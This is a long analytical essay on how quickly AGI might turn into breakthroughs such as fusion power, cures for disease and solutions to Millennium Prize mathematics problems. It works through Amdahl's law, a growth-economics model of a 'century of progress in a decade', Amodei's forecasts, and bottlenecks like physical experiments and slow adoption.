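# From AGI to fusion power and other breakthroughs: how long would they take?

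## What counts as a breakthrough, and when the clock starts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that skilled people do. Many people who expect it soon also expect it to bring technologies that scientists and engineers have pursued for decades, such as fusion power, useful quantum computers and cures for common diseases. Published answers to how long these would take after AGI differ widely. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks a large population of superhuman AI agents would likely have near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process" (quoted in Denain and Ho, 2026, *The missing half of AI futurism debates*). Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), considers what AI could do for biology and other fields in 5 to 10 years. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, compares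 AI with the office computer, which took more than a decade to show up in productivity figures, and suspects that science will adapt no faster. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, leave open whether to expect explosive change over months or slow shifts over decades.

This spread arises partly because forecasters disagree about how much of the remaining work is thinking, and partly because they measure different intervals. The lag is the time from AGI to a stated milestone in a given technology, and forecasters choose different start and end points for it.

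### The start of the interval

OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender (2025) quote in *The Myth of AGI*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Genewein and colleagues set a lower bar, roughly the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His 5-to-10-year timeline starts only when such a system exists.

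Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner.

The choice of definition can move a lag by years. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median forecast in October 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI system was September 2027, and for the first "general" one November 2030. Suppose that a fusion plant starts selling electricity in January 2036. Its lag is a little over eight years by the weaker definition and about five by the stronger. The forecasts do not even fit together neatly. Another group of Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI, which would put it in early 2030, before the first "general" system. (Adding medians is rough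 arithmetic, and the range on that last forecast runs from 8 months to almost 10 years.)

Some people would start the clock in 2026. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and a computer checked the proof. A week before, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI also does a lot of less celebrated work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies.

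People disagree about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI. When the model was released in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that "AGI has arrived". Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. In the society's comparison, Astra's scores were uneven: 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told the journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came long ago with the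 first large language models, because they were general even though they were not very good. On that view, generality and skill are separate, so a forecast that begins "after AGI" has to specify both.

The date of AGI may not be the date that matters for a given technology. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, since current models are. A field that depends only on those tasks will not need AI to master the rest. Under any definition of AGI that AI has yet to meet, the Riemann hypothesis had a negative lag, meaning that it was resolved before AGI arrived.

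### The end of the interval

A breakthrough can pass through four milestones: a result on paper, a working demonstration, a first commercial unit, and a large share of use. Nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the sun, shows how easily people confuse them. In October 2026, *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Google's model Gemini 4 Argon had helped to settle a 59-year-old conjecture in a few hours, and one version of the headline read "It's over, AI won".

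That was a result on paper. Someone who hears that "AI solves fusion" might instead picture a demonstration, in which a machine's fuel releases more energy than went into heating it. An investor would probably mean the first plant that sells electricity at a profit. A climate scientist might mean a world that gets a fifth of its electricity from fusion, which would require hundreds of plants, factories to make their parts, and owners willing to replace the power plants they already run. Two forecasters could agree on all the facts and still give answers of two years and forty years, because they have different milestones in mind.

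The importance of each milestone varies by field. A theorem is finished once it is written down and someone has checked it. A drug candidate on paper is of little use to patients, and its working demonstration is a clinical trial.

Many steps between the milestones are calendar-bound, meaning that their length depends on construction, physical testing, biology or law, and more thinking does little to shorten them. Blekhman lists many such steps in biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, if it is awarded at all. Mice with the right genes take many months to breed, and some disease models give no useful reading until the animals are old. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and ethics boards, biosafety committees and university lawyers each add months. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, sorts the obstacles more broadly into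 experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation, and argues that even a very powerful AI directly addresses only some of them.

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, accepts much of the objection that AI capable of doing science should also be able to plan experiments, fill in applications and check results, and so shorten these steps too. On this account, though, no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made, or the authority to accept a risk on the public's behalf, which has to come from an institution that can be held accountable.

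### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing shows how much these steps matter. Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much faster a program would run if engineers sped up only part of it, and the same reasoning applies to a research project. Suppose the project takes one unit of time without AI. A share s of that time stays as it was, and AI does the rest k times faster. The project now takes s + (1 − s)/k, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

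speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If a tenth of the time cannot be compressed (s = 0.1), the project can go at most 10 times faster, so a 20-year project would still take at least two years. If half the time cannot be compressed (s = 0.5) and AI does the other half 100 times faster, the speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2, and the 20 years become roughly 10.

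| Share of time not sped up (s) | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The bottom row is close to Blekhman's example. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

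That example concerns AI that helps with a few tasks, but AGI by definition helps with nearly all mental tasks. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* withdraws an earlier objection to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously. The objection was that Amdahl's law would limit the acceleration. Readers had explained that the scenario's "superhuman AI researcher" must, by definition, outdo people at whatever research task would otherwise be the bottleneck. After AGI, then, s should contain very little thinking and consist mostly of calendar-bound work.

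Even so, the law can mislead, because it takes the division of the work as given. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists this fixed split among the assumptions that no longer suit modern computers, and it suits research even less. Better thinking may remove the need for a slow step altogether. Finding the structure of one protein by X-ray crystallography could take years and cost about $100,000, Google DeepMind (2024) notes, whereas its AlphaFold database offers 200 million predicted structures at once and for free. For many purposes a biologist can now skip the experiment. (AlphaFold did learn from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, so the slow work came first.)

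In the 20-year project with s = 0.5, raising k from 100 to infinity saves about five weeks. If better-chosen experiments halve the slow part instead, the project falls from about 10 years to about 5. Amodei has this kind of effect in mind when he expects other limits to hold intelligence back at first, and intelligence to increasingly find ways around them. Fast and slow forecasts probably differ mainly on how far that can go, which can't be calculated from the formula.

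Sometimes shortening a slow step takes money and preparation rather than cleverness. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It did this largely by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby.

Finishing more projects is also different from finishing one project sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to teams of AI agents, but also presents a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, under which extra capacity can go into doing more work in the same time. A thousand drug programmes might run side by side, each taking nearly as long as before. Medicine would then advance much faster, but a patient waiting for one particular drug would notice little change. The extra projects may also slow one another down because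 they need the same laboratories. DeBardeleben points out that particle accelerators have finite beam time and telescopes have limited observing schedules, however many hypotheses there are to test.

### Estimating a lag for one technology

Using any of this requires an estimate of how much slow work a particular technology still needs. Denain and Ho complain that almost nobody makes one. Their July 2026 essay, published in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI but presenting their own views, splits the usual fast forecast into two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, which they find quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could then build almost anything within a couple of years. That depends on how hard the thing is to build, and they find very little work on that question.

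They propose a procedure with three steps. The first is to choose a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The second is to state assumptions about the AI, for instance that each AI can replace a remote worker and needs one H100, a common AI chip, to run. One could also specify how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. The third is to estimate how long these AIs would take, or what resources they would need.

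Economists have asked what AGI would do to growth, but Denain and Ho doubt that output figures reveal much about particular technologies, such as whether people would have reached the stars if world output rose a hundredfold. Engineers have long sketched routes to distant technologies, usually without saying what AI would add. The only public example Denain and Ho can think of that combines a technical route with the effect of AI is Damon Binder's estimate of how fast robots could expand solar power. Their complaint that such work is scarce seems fair, if slightly strong. Amodei specifies his AI carefully and gives a number of years for the result, but he forecasts progress in whole fields, while the procedure requires one defined machine or treatment.

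Denain and Ho answer the objection that the future is too uncertain for such exercises with cases where similar ones worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before one existed. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes and that the failures might look far worse. They add that showing a plausible route is easier than naming a date. That is true, but estimating a lag means estimating a date. Tsiolkovsky was right about the physics, and a demonstration still took four decades.

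The other objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho reply by modeling something weaker, a billion AIs that are each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If these could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter ones surely could too. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a superintelligence might still find a faster way even if the billion experts needed thirty years. In that case, Denain and Ho claim only that the result would show which abilities to argue about. The reason for the delay would also matter, since a smarter designer might shorten thirty years of hard design work much more than thirty years of waiting for test results.

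## The forecast of a century of progress in a decade

People who expect fast progress after AGI often speak of a hundred years of progress in ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make this forecast for technology as a whole and support it with a small model from growth economics. Amodei makes a similar forecast for biology and medicine, drawing mostly on experience as a biologist. To illustrate the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the century after 1925 into a decade. In this timeline, people first walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

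### How fast research effort grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the number of people doing research, using estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. These estimates show that the world's effective number of researchers grew roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the pace of technological progress stayed about the same. In their model, MacAskill and Moorhouse round the growth in researchers to 4% a year. That rate will be hard to sustain, because the world's population is growing by only about 1% a year and its growth is slowing.

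They measure AI research effort by the number of people working remotely who would contribute as much. When they wrote, in early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year. At that rate, AI equal to 100,000 human researchers would overtake the world's ten million human researchers in about 17 months. Genewein and colleagues report that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year since 2023, depending on the study, so assuming a tenfold fall still looks reasonable.

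The figure of 25 leaves out any gain from cleverer models, so it could be too low. It could also be too high, because the trends may not last. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore work out a conservative scenario for the ten years after AI research effort has matched the human total. In it, companies can't train models with more computing power because they have run out of electricity, and AI does not set off a loop in which it keeps improving itself. Better algorithms still make models 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power for running them doubles. Effort then grows 5-fold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold. (The paper's prose at one point puts the conservative figure at ten billion, but the factors in its table multiply to ten million.)

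### From effort to progress

A thousand times more research does not produce a thousand times more progress. The model allows for this with an equation that economists have long used for ordinary growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. "Technology" means productivity, roughly how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital.

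The exponent λ accounts for what economists call "stepping on toes", where some researchers duplicate one another's work when many work at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so a hundredfold rise in effort speeds up progress only about 32 times. The exponent β accounts for "fishing out", where ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. They set β at 2.4, so each doubling of the level of technology makes a given amount of effort about five times less productive.

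With effort growing 4% a year, these values give steady progress of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century at that rate raises the level of technology about 3.5 times. To fit that century into ten years, technology has to grow ten times faster than usual throughout the decade. Speeding it up tenfold immediately takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times as much effort. Researchers then use up the easy ideas ten times faster, so effort must also grow ten times faster, by 40% a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over the decade. The total rise in effort is 21.5 × 29, or roughly 620-fold.

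A workforce can't grow 21.5-fold overnight. If effort grows at a steady rate, it has to end up higher to make up for the slow start. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it must roughly double every year, which over ten years gives their thousandfold rise. Solving the equation with continuous growth gives about 81 years of progress for a thousandfold rise, and a full century for a rise of about 2,700-fold. The difference hardly matters because the forecast rise is ten-millionfold.

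So far the calculation includes only thinking. Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people's hands, and some experiments take a long time. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in effort another tenfold, to 10,000-fold. The factor of ten is a judgement, though a footnote gives some basis for it. Labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development, so they replace S with C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is everything physical. In the continuous version, if P does not grow, the extra factor should be nearer 30 than 10. Ten would be about right if the world's laboratories and equipment grew 13-fold over the decade.

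### Changing the assumptions

The table gives the continuous solution for several versions of the model. The middle column shows the rise in AI research effort that would produce a century of progress in ten years. The last column shows the progress in the conservative scenario, in which effort rises ten-million-fold. Versions with a different λ also have a different β, so that the model still gives 1.25% a year in ordinary times.

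| Version of the model | Rise in effort needed | Progress in the conservative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is the only input, λ = 0.75 | 2,700-fold | 280 years |
| No duplication of work, λ = 1 | 900-fold | 310 years |
| More duplication, λ = 0.5 | 27,000-fold | 220 years |
| Physical inputs have a weight of 30% and do not grow | 80,000-fold | 170 years |
| Physical inputs have a weight of 50% and do not grow | 7.5 million-fold | 100 years |
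| Physical inputs have a weight of 70% and do not grow | 290 billion-fold | 46 years |

Duplication matters less than one might expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that λ would be closer to 1 for AI, meaning less duplication, because some of what looks like duplication among human researchers may come from hiring less able people as the workforce grows. But a million copies of one model might all produce the same idea at once. The conservative scenario still yields two or three centuries of progress in either case.

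The weight of physical inputs matters much more. Once it passes about half, the conservative scenario no longer yields a century.

Progress also grows much more slowly than the amount of AI. If thinking is the only input, a tenfold rise in effort gives about 20 years of progress in the decade, and a hundredfold rise gives about 43. The aggressive scenario ends with ten million times more effort than the conservative one but gives only a little over twice as much progress, about 660 years.

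All these results extrapolate far beyond the evidence for the equation. Economists estimated λ and β from most of a century of data, during which research effort grew about 20-fold. Nobody has observed what happens to either parameter when effort grows a million-fold in ten years. The model is probably more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for estimating a number of years.

### Amodei's compressed 21st century

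Amodei expects powerful AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, and calls this the "compressed 21st century". Amodei estimates that major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques, come about once a year and arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include CRISPR, a method of editing genes in living organisms, and better microscopes. Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers.

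There are three reasons to think that a lack of talent is what holds these discoveries back. Very few people make them, and often the same people make several. Many discoveries also come late. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Finally, the successful projects are often small ones that few people believed in, so money doesn't seem decisive.

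Each of these observations has another possible explanation. A scientist with one big discovery attracts funding and good students, who help with the next. CRISPR looks overdue partly because everyone now knows that it works. The essay also leaves out the small, unfashionable projects that failed. Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse's model would give roughly a tenfold speed-up for the AI that Amodei describes. Five million copies working at 40 times human speed would do the work of 200 million people. That is about 20 times the world's research workforce, close to the 21.5 times required for a tenfold speed-up in the model. Sustaining that pace would also require research effort to keep growing by 40% a year.

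Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might help them mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
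- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead, however good the predictor.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Many of these limits, though not physical laws, may eventually be overcome, for instance if a laboratory method replaces an animal experiment. But the delays they cause explain why the forecast is for 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years and not in one. Experiments and new equipment take time, and scientists have to go through a certain number of rounds to learn what they can't deduce. Amodei is "very skeptical" of a century of progress in one year, yet open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10. On this view, the slow steps set a minimum time, but beyond that, a great deal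 can happen in parallel.

Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will speed up science less than people imagine, because a lack of intelligence will no longer be the main limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more growth in AI after it reaches human level, although in their equation too, most of that growth does little to speed up science.

The forecast covers biology, including neuroscience and mental health. Amodei is less confident about economic development, where corruption and weak institutions are obstacles, and sees no strong reason to think that AI will inherently favour peace or democracy. The essay mentions energy and manufacturing as promising uses of AI but sets them aside, so citing it as a forecast for fusion power goes beyond what it claims.

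Amodei has not lengthened the timeline since. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asked readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appeared in about 2027, equal to 50 million people more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. According to a summary by the website i-SCOOP, the essay again describes a century of change in a decade, with economic growth eventually reaching 10 to 20% a year. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that in September Amodei still gave 5 to 10 years for curing most diseases. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, quotes him from a November video for investors ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

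That is bolder than the 2024 essay in one respect, because the quoted sentence doesn't make the timeline depend on the arrival of powerful AI. The essay counted its years only from that arrival, and it set different goals for the four diseases, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) calls the claim a "wild prediction", and pitches to investors do reward optimism. But the end date has hardly changed. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that all this might happen in 7 to 12 years if AI developed quickly, which means between late 2031 and late 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also means by late 2036.

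### Ideas get harder to find

A common objection is that research yields less and less for the same effort. In Bloom's figures, 20 times as many researchers produced about the same rate of progress. Using a great deal of AI in science might then bring a short burst of discoveries before progress returned to its old pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply that the exponent β in their equation already accounts for this effect, but that reply depends on AI research effort continuing to grow. If the number of AI researchers is fixed, however large, progress speeds up at first and then slows. For example, if research effort jumps 21.5-fold and then stays level, progress is ten times faster than normal on the first day but only about 2.5 times faster after ten years. The first decade brings about 46 years of progress, and the next about 19.

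So it matters whether the growth of AI will slow down. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues ask what might delay the step from AGI to superintelligence. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. Growth could become faster still if AI also speeds up AI research. In finite systems, however, frictions usually bring growth rates down well before they become extreme, which produces an S-shaped curve. It is unknown at what point AI's growth will start to slow.

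Genewein and colleagues describe several possible frictions. Developers may run short of good training data, although AI systems might generate more by acting in simulations and the real world. Each new ability may take exponentially more computing power than the last, in which case even exponential growth in computing would bring only slow, steady gains. More advanced models may also need much more computing power to run, so fewer could run at once, and companies may use much of their new capacity for AI development or simulations. Genewein and colleagues leave out robotics and regulation, so these are frictions in AI progress, and a technology that depends on AI will have others.

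They also show how much could happen even if many of these problems turned out to be serious. Suppose spending on computers stops growing and AI gets no cleverer. Better chips and more efficient software would still cut the cost of a given AI task at least 4-fold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If AI could already do a researcher's job and effort grew 4-fold a year, the equation with thinking as its only input would give about 230 years of progress in a decade. A slowdown in AI would therefore have to be drastic, or come before AI reached the human level, to make the forecast wrong by itself, and the assumption about physical inputs is more likely to fail.

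### Weak links

A research project may be only as fast as its slowest input. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a similar argument about whole economies, that as machines take over more tasks, growth comes to depend on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Applied to research, this argument challenges the form of MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation as well as its numbers.

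When they combine thinking and equipment as C^0.7 × P^0.3, they assume that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, at a steep and rising price. With enough thinking, one microscope could do the work of a thousand. Suppose instead that the two combine like this:

research effort = 1 / (0.7/C + 0.3/P)

This version of the formula has the same form as Amdahl's law. If P stays at 1, research effort can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times its starting level, even with infinite thinking. Progress then moves at no more than 2.5 times its usual speed, and a decade yields about 18 years of progress. The conservative and aggressive scenarios give practically the same answer because thinking is no longer scarce in either. In the conservative scenario, the other version gives 170 years of progress instead of 18, although both give physical inputs the same weight of 0.3. Neither version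 has been tested under anything like these conditions.

In one of their replies, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy parts of biology could supply a century of development even if particle physics made no progress. They weaken this argument in a footnote, where they concede that productivity does not follow from a simple average of progress in each field, because a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Farming, for example, now accounts for less than 1% of US output after huge gains in productivity. A century of progress in mathematics might therefore make little difference to what people can buy.

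They also reply that if equipment were scarce, AI could reanalyze existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most informative experiment. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, shows how far substitution can sometimes go. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to produce what it did in one year. Nobody would have paid for most of those experiments, though, so the gain in useful knowledge was surely smaller. In particle physics, by contrast, physicists have not been able to work out by reasoning alone which of their theories is right.

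People would also build more laboratories, because thinking would be nearly free and equipment would be scarce. In the weak-link version, expanding everything physical tenfold over the decade raises the result from 18 years of progress to about 36. A full century of progress takes an expansion of around 630-fold, which is conceivable only with an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories and more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such an explosion to follow, so if weak links strongly limit progress, their forecast for technology depends on their forecast for robots.

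The evidence probably doesn't favour one formula for the whole of science. Thinking can replace a lot of equipment in some fields and hardly any in others, and it may replace more over ten years than over one. Progress on a particular technology depends on that technology's own weak link, and an average across all research is a poor guide to it.

### Steps that come one after another

More equipment doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this in another footnote, crediting the point to Phil Trammell. As the AI workforce grows, it first takes on the work that many researchers can do in parallel. Eventually extra researchers can do almost nothing useful until earlier experiments finish.

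In a version of the model that reflects this, progress rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount of speed. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times faster. That would be just enough for a century of progress in a decade, but this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that when this effect is included, the case "no longer seems clear". At its usual strength, the effect reduces the result to about 40 years of progress. Amodei answers this sort of problem by arguing that many important discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, so hundreds of them could proceed in parallel. Biologists could try to estimate from past discoveries how many do depend on one another, but neither work attempts this.

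In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Jacky Liang identifies human effort as the serial part. He models a task as a list of decisions. Some are routine, and AI can handle them. Others are new enough that the AI can't tell what the person in charge would want, so that person has to specify it and also check and correct the AI's work. If new decisions make up a constant share of the list, a task twice as long needs twice as much human effort. A better AI reduces the effort per decision, but human effort stays proportional to the size of the task until the AI needs no help.

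In one of Liang's simulations, each decision took 1.05 units of human effort when the AI could infer nothing about what the person wanted, and 0.06 units, mostly spent on checking, when it could infer 99% of it. People could then direct about 17 times as much work, but a million more copies of the same AI would not increase that gain. As Liang acknowledges, the simulations only show what the model's assumptions imply and do not test them against real projects.

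The model's weak point for a world with AGI is its assumption that people must make the new decisions. Liang excludes AI that pursues its own goals from the model, and says that AI able to learn during a task could also invalidate the result. Automatic checks, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs, remove much of the human checking. AGI by definition can do nearly all of this mental work, including deciding what to try next. The bottleneck would then remain only where people insisted on deciding, for example because they wanted to approve risky experiments or did not yet trust the AI. Liang still regards Amodei's 5 to 10 years as consistent with the model, which is meant to explain why the answer isn't 5 to 10 months.

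### Slow adoption

Even a finished invention changes little until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect people and institutions to set the pace at which AI spreads. Genewein and colleagues consider this a real possibility, in which AGI has effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and arrives slowly enough for societies to adapt without great disruption.

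Slow adoption affects the century-in-a-decade forecast because the model measures technology by productivity. A better battery raises productivity only after factories have made it and customers have bought it. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a delay of a few years between research and its effects would postpone the fast decade without cancelling it. That is correct if the delay is fixed, but if institutions can handle only a limited number of inventions a year, ten times as many will form a queue, and the delay will get longer as the queue grows.

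To illustrate the difficulty, MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that if technology moved ten times faster while people stayed the same, it would be as though everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They also describe a delay that nobody would notice in ordinary times. In the United States, the meeting on emergency authorisation of the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

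Amodei uses the same vaccines to argue that institutions can move quickly when something works very well. Regulators approved them in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Medicine also has a better record than most fields of putting its inventions to use. But a pandemic gave every government the same urgent reason to act, and a hundred useful new treatments arriving together would have to compete for attention. Amodei allows for something like this in a footnote, writing that the forecast pace is probably close to the most society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

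### What time savings can show

AI can save scientists a lot of time and still speed up research far less than the forecast requires. Suppose that AI saves a researcher seven hours in a 40-hour week. The researcher can then do the same work in 33 hours, or about 21% more work if all the saved time goes to research. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, 21% more effort speeds up progress by about 15%, but their century in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up. This comparison is rough because time saved doesn't measure the quality of the work. Saving hours on an unnecessary task adds nothing to progress, while an hour of AI help that leads to a better question may be worth far more than an hour saved on paperwork.

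A growing backlog of untested hypotheses wouldn't by itself settle whether the weak-link argument is right, because Amodei would also expect one in the early stages. Untested hypotheses will pile up if AI makes them easier to think of and testing continues at its old speed. The two views differ over what happens next. The backlog could shrink if laboratories automated their experiments, or if AI became good enough at ranking hypotheses for researchers to discard most of them safely. It could also grow for years without harm if researchers tested the best ideas first.

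The hours that an AI assistant saves also cannot show how fast a laboratory would go if AI could plan its studies, run its equipment and interpret the results. Measuring the same laboratories repeatedly could give some idea of the trend. If the hours saved rose from 7 to 20 while the number of completed experiments stayed the same, that would be a sign that weak links were already holding research back, at least in those laboratories.

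## Mathematics and theoretical physics: problems that need no laboratory

Mathematics has fewer steps that take a fixed amount of time than almost any other field where people expect AI breakthroughs, because mathematicians don't need reactors, animals or patients. If forecasts of fast progress are right for any field, they should be right for mathematics. Theoretical physics has the same advantage until physicists have to test a theory against measurements.

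### The forecast

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty "superforecasters", people with very good records in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions, which range from electricity use to the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs.

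One early question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and a quarter at 30% or less. This is a fairly low bar, since a solution by a mathematician who had a lot of help from AI would count.

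On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved one of the six remaining problems. Earlier that summer, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* had called them "as far out of reach for AI as they are for humans". OpenAI's Astra had failed to solve them, although Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, thought that more computing power might change that.

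### The results of 2026

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and which engineers use to design aircraft. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so the equations would stop describing them at that point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations do allow it. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it spins faster.

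The official problem comes in four versions, two of which allow a force, and settling any one is enough. Some critics nevertheless regard the specially designed force as a loophole, according to the Taiwanese journalist 陳 (2026) in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*. In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a proof for a fluid with no force on it, but by the end of the month they had not released the computer calculations it depends on. On the day of that announcement, Alpöge also published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

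陳 describes where all seven problems stood at the end of November:

| Problem | Position |
|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–03 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | AI settled the version with a force in September 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026 |
| Yang–Mills theory | AI proved in October 2026 that the theory exists mathematically; the "mass gap" half is open |
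| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | OpenAI has partial results |
| Hodge conjecture | OpenAI has partial results |
| P versus NP | Open |

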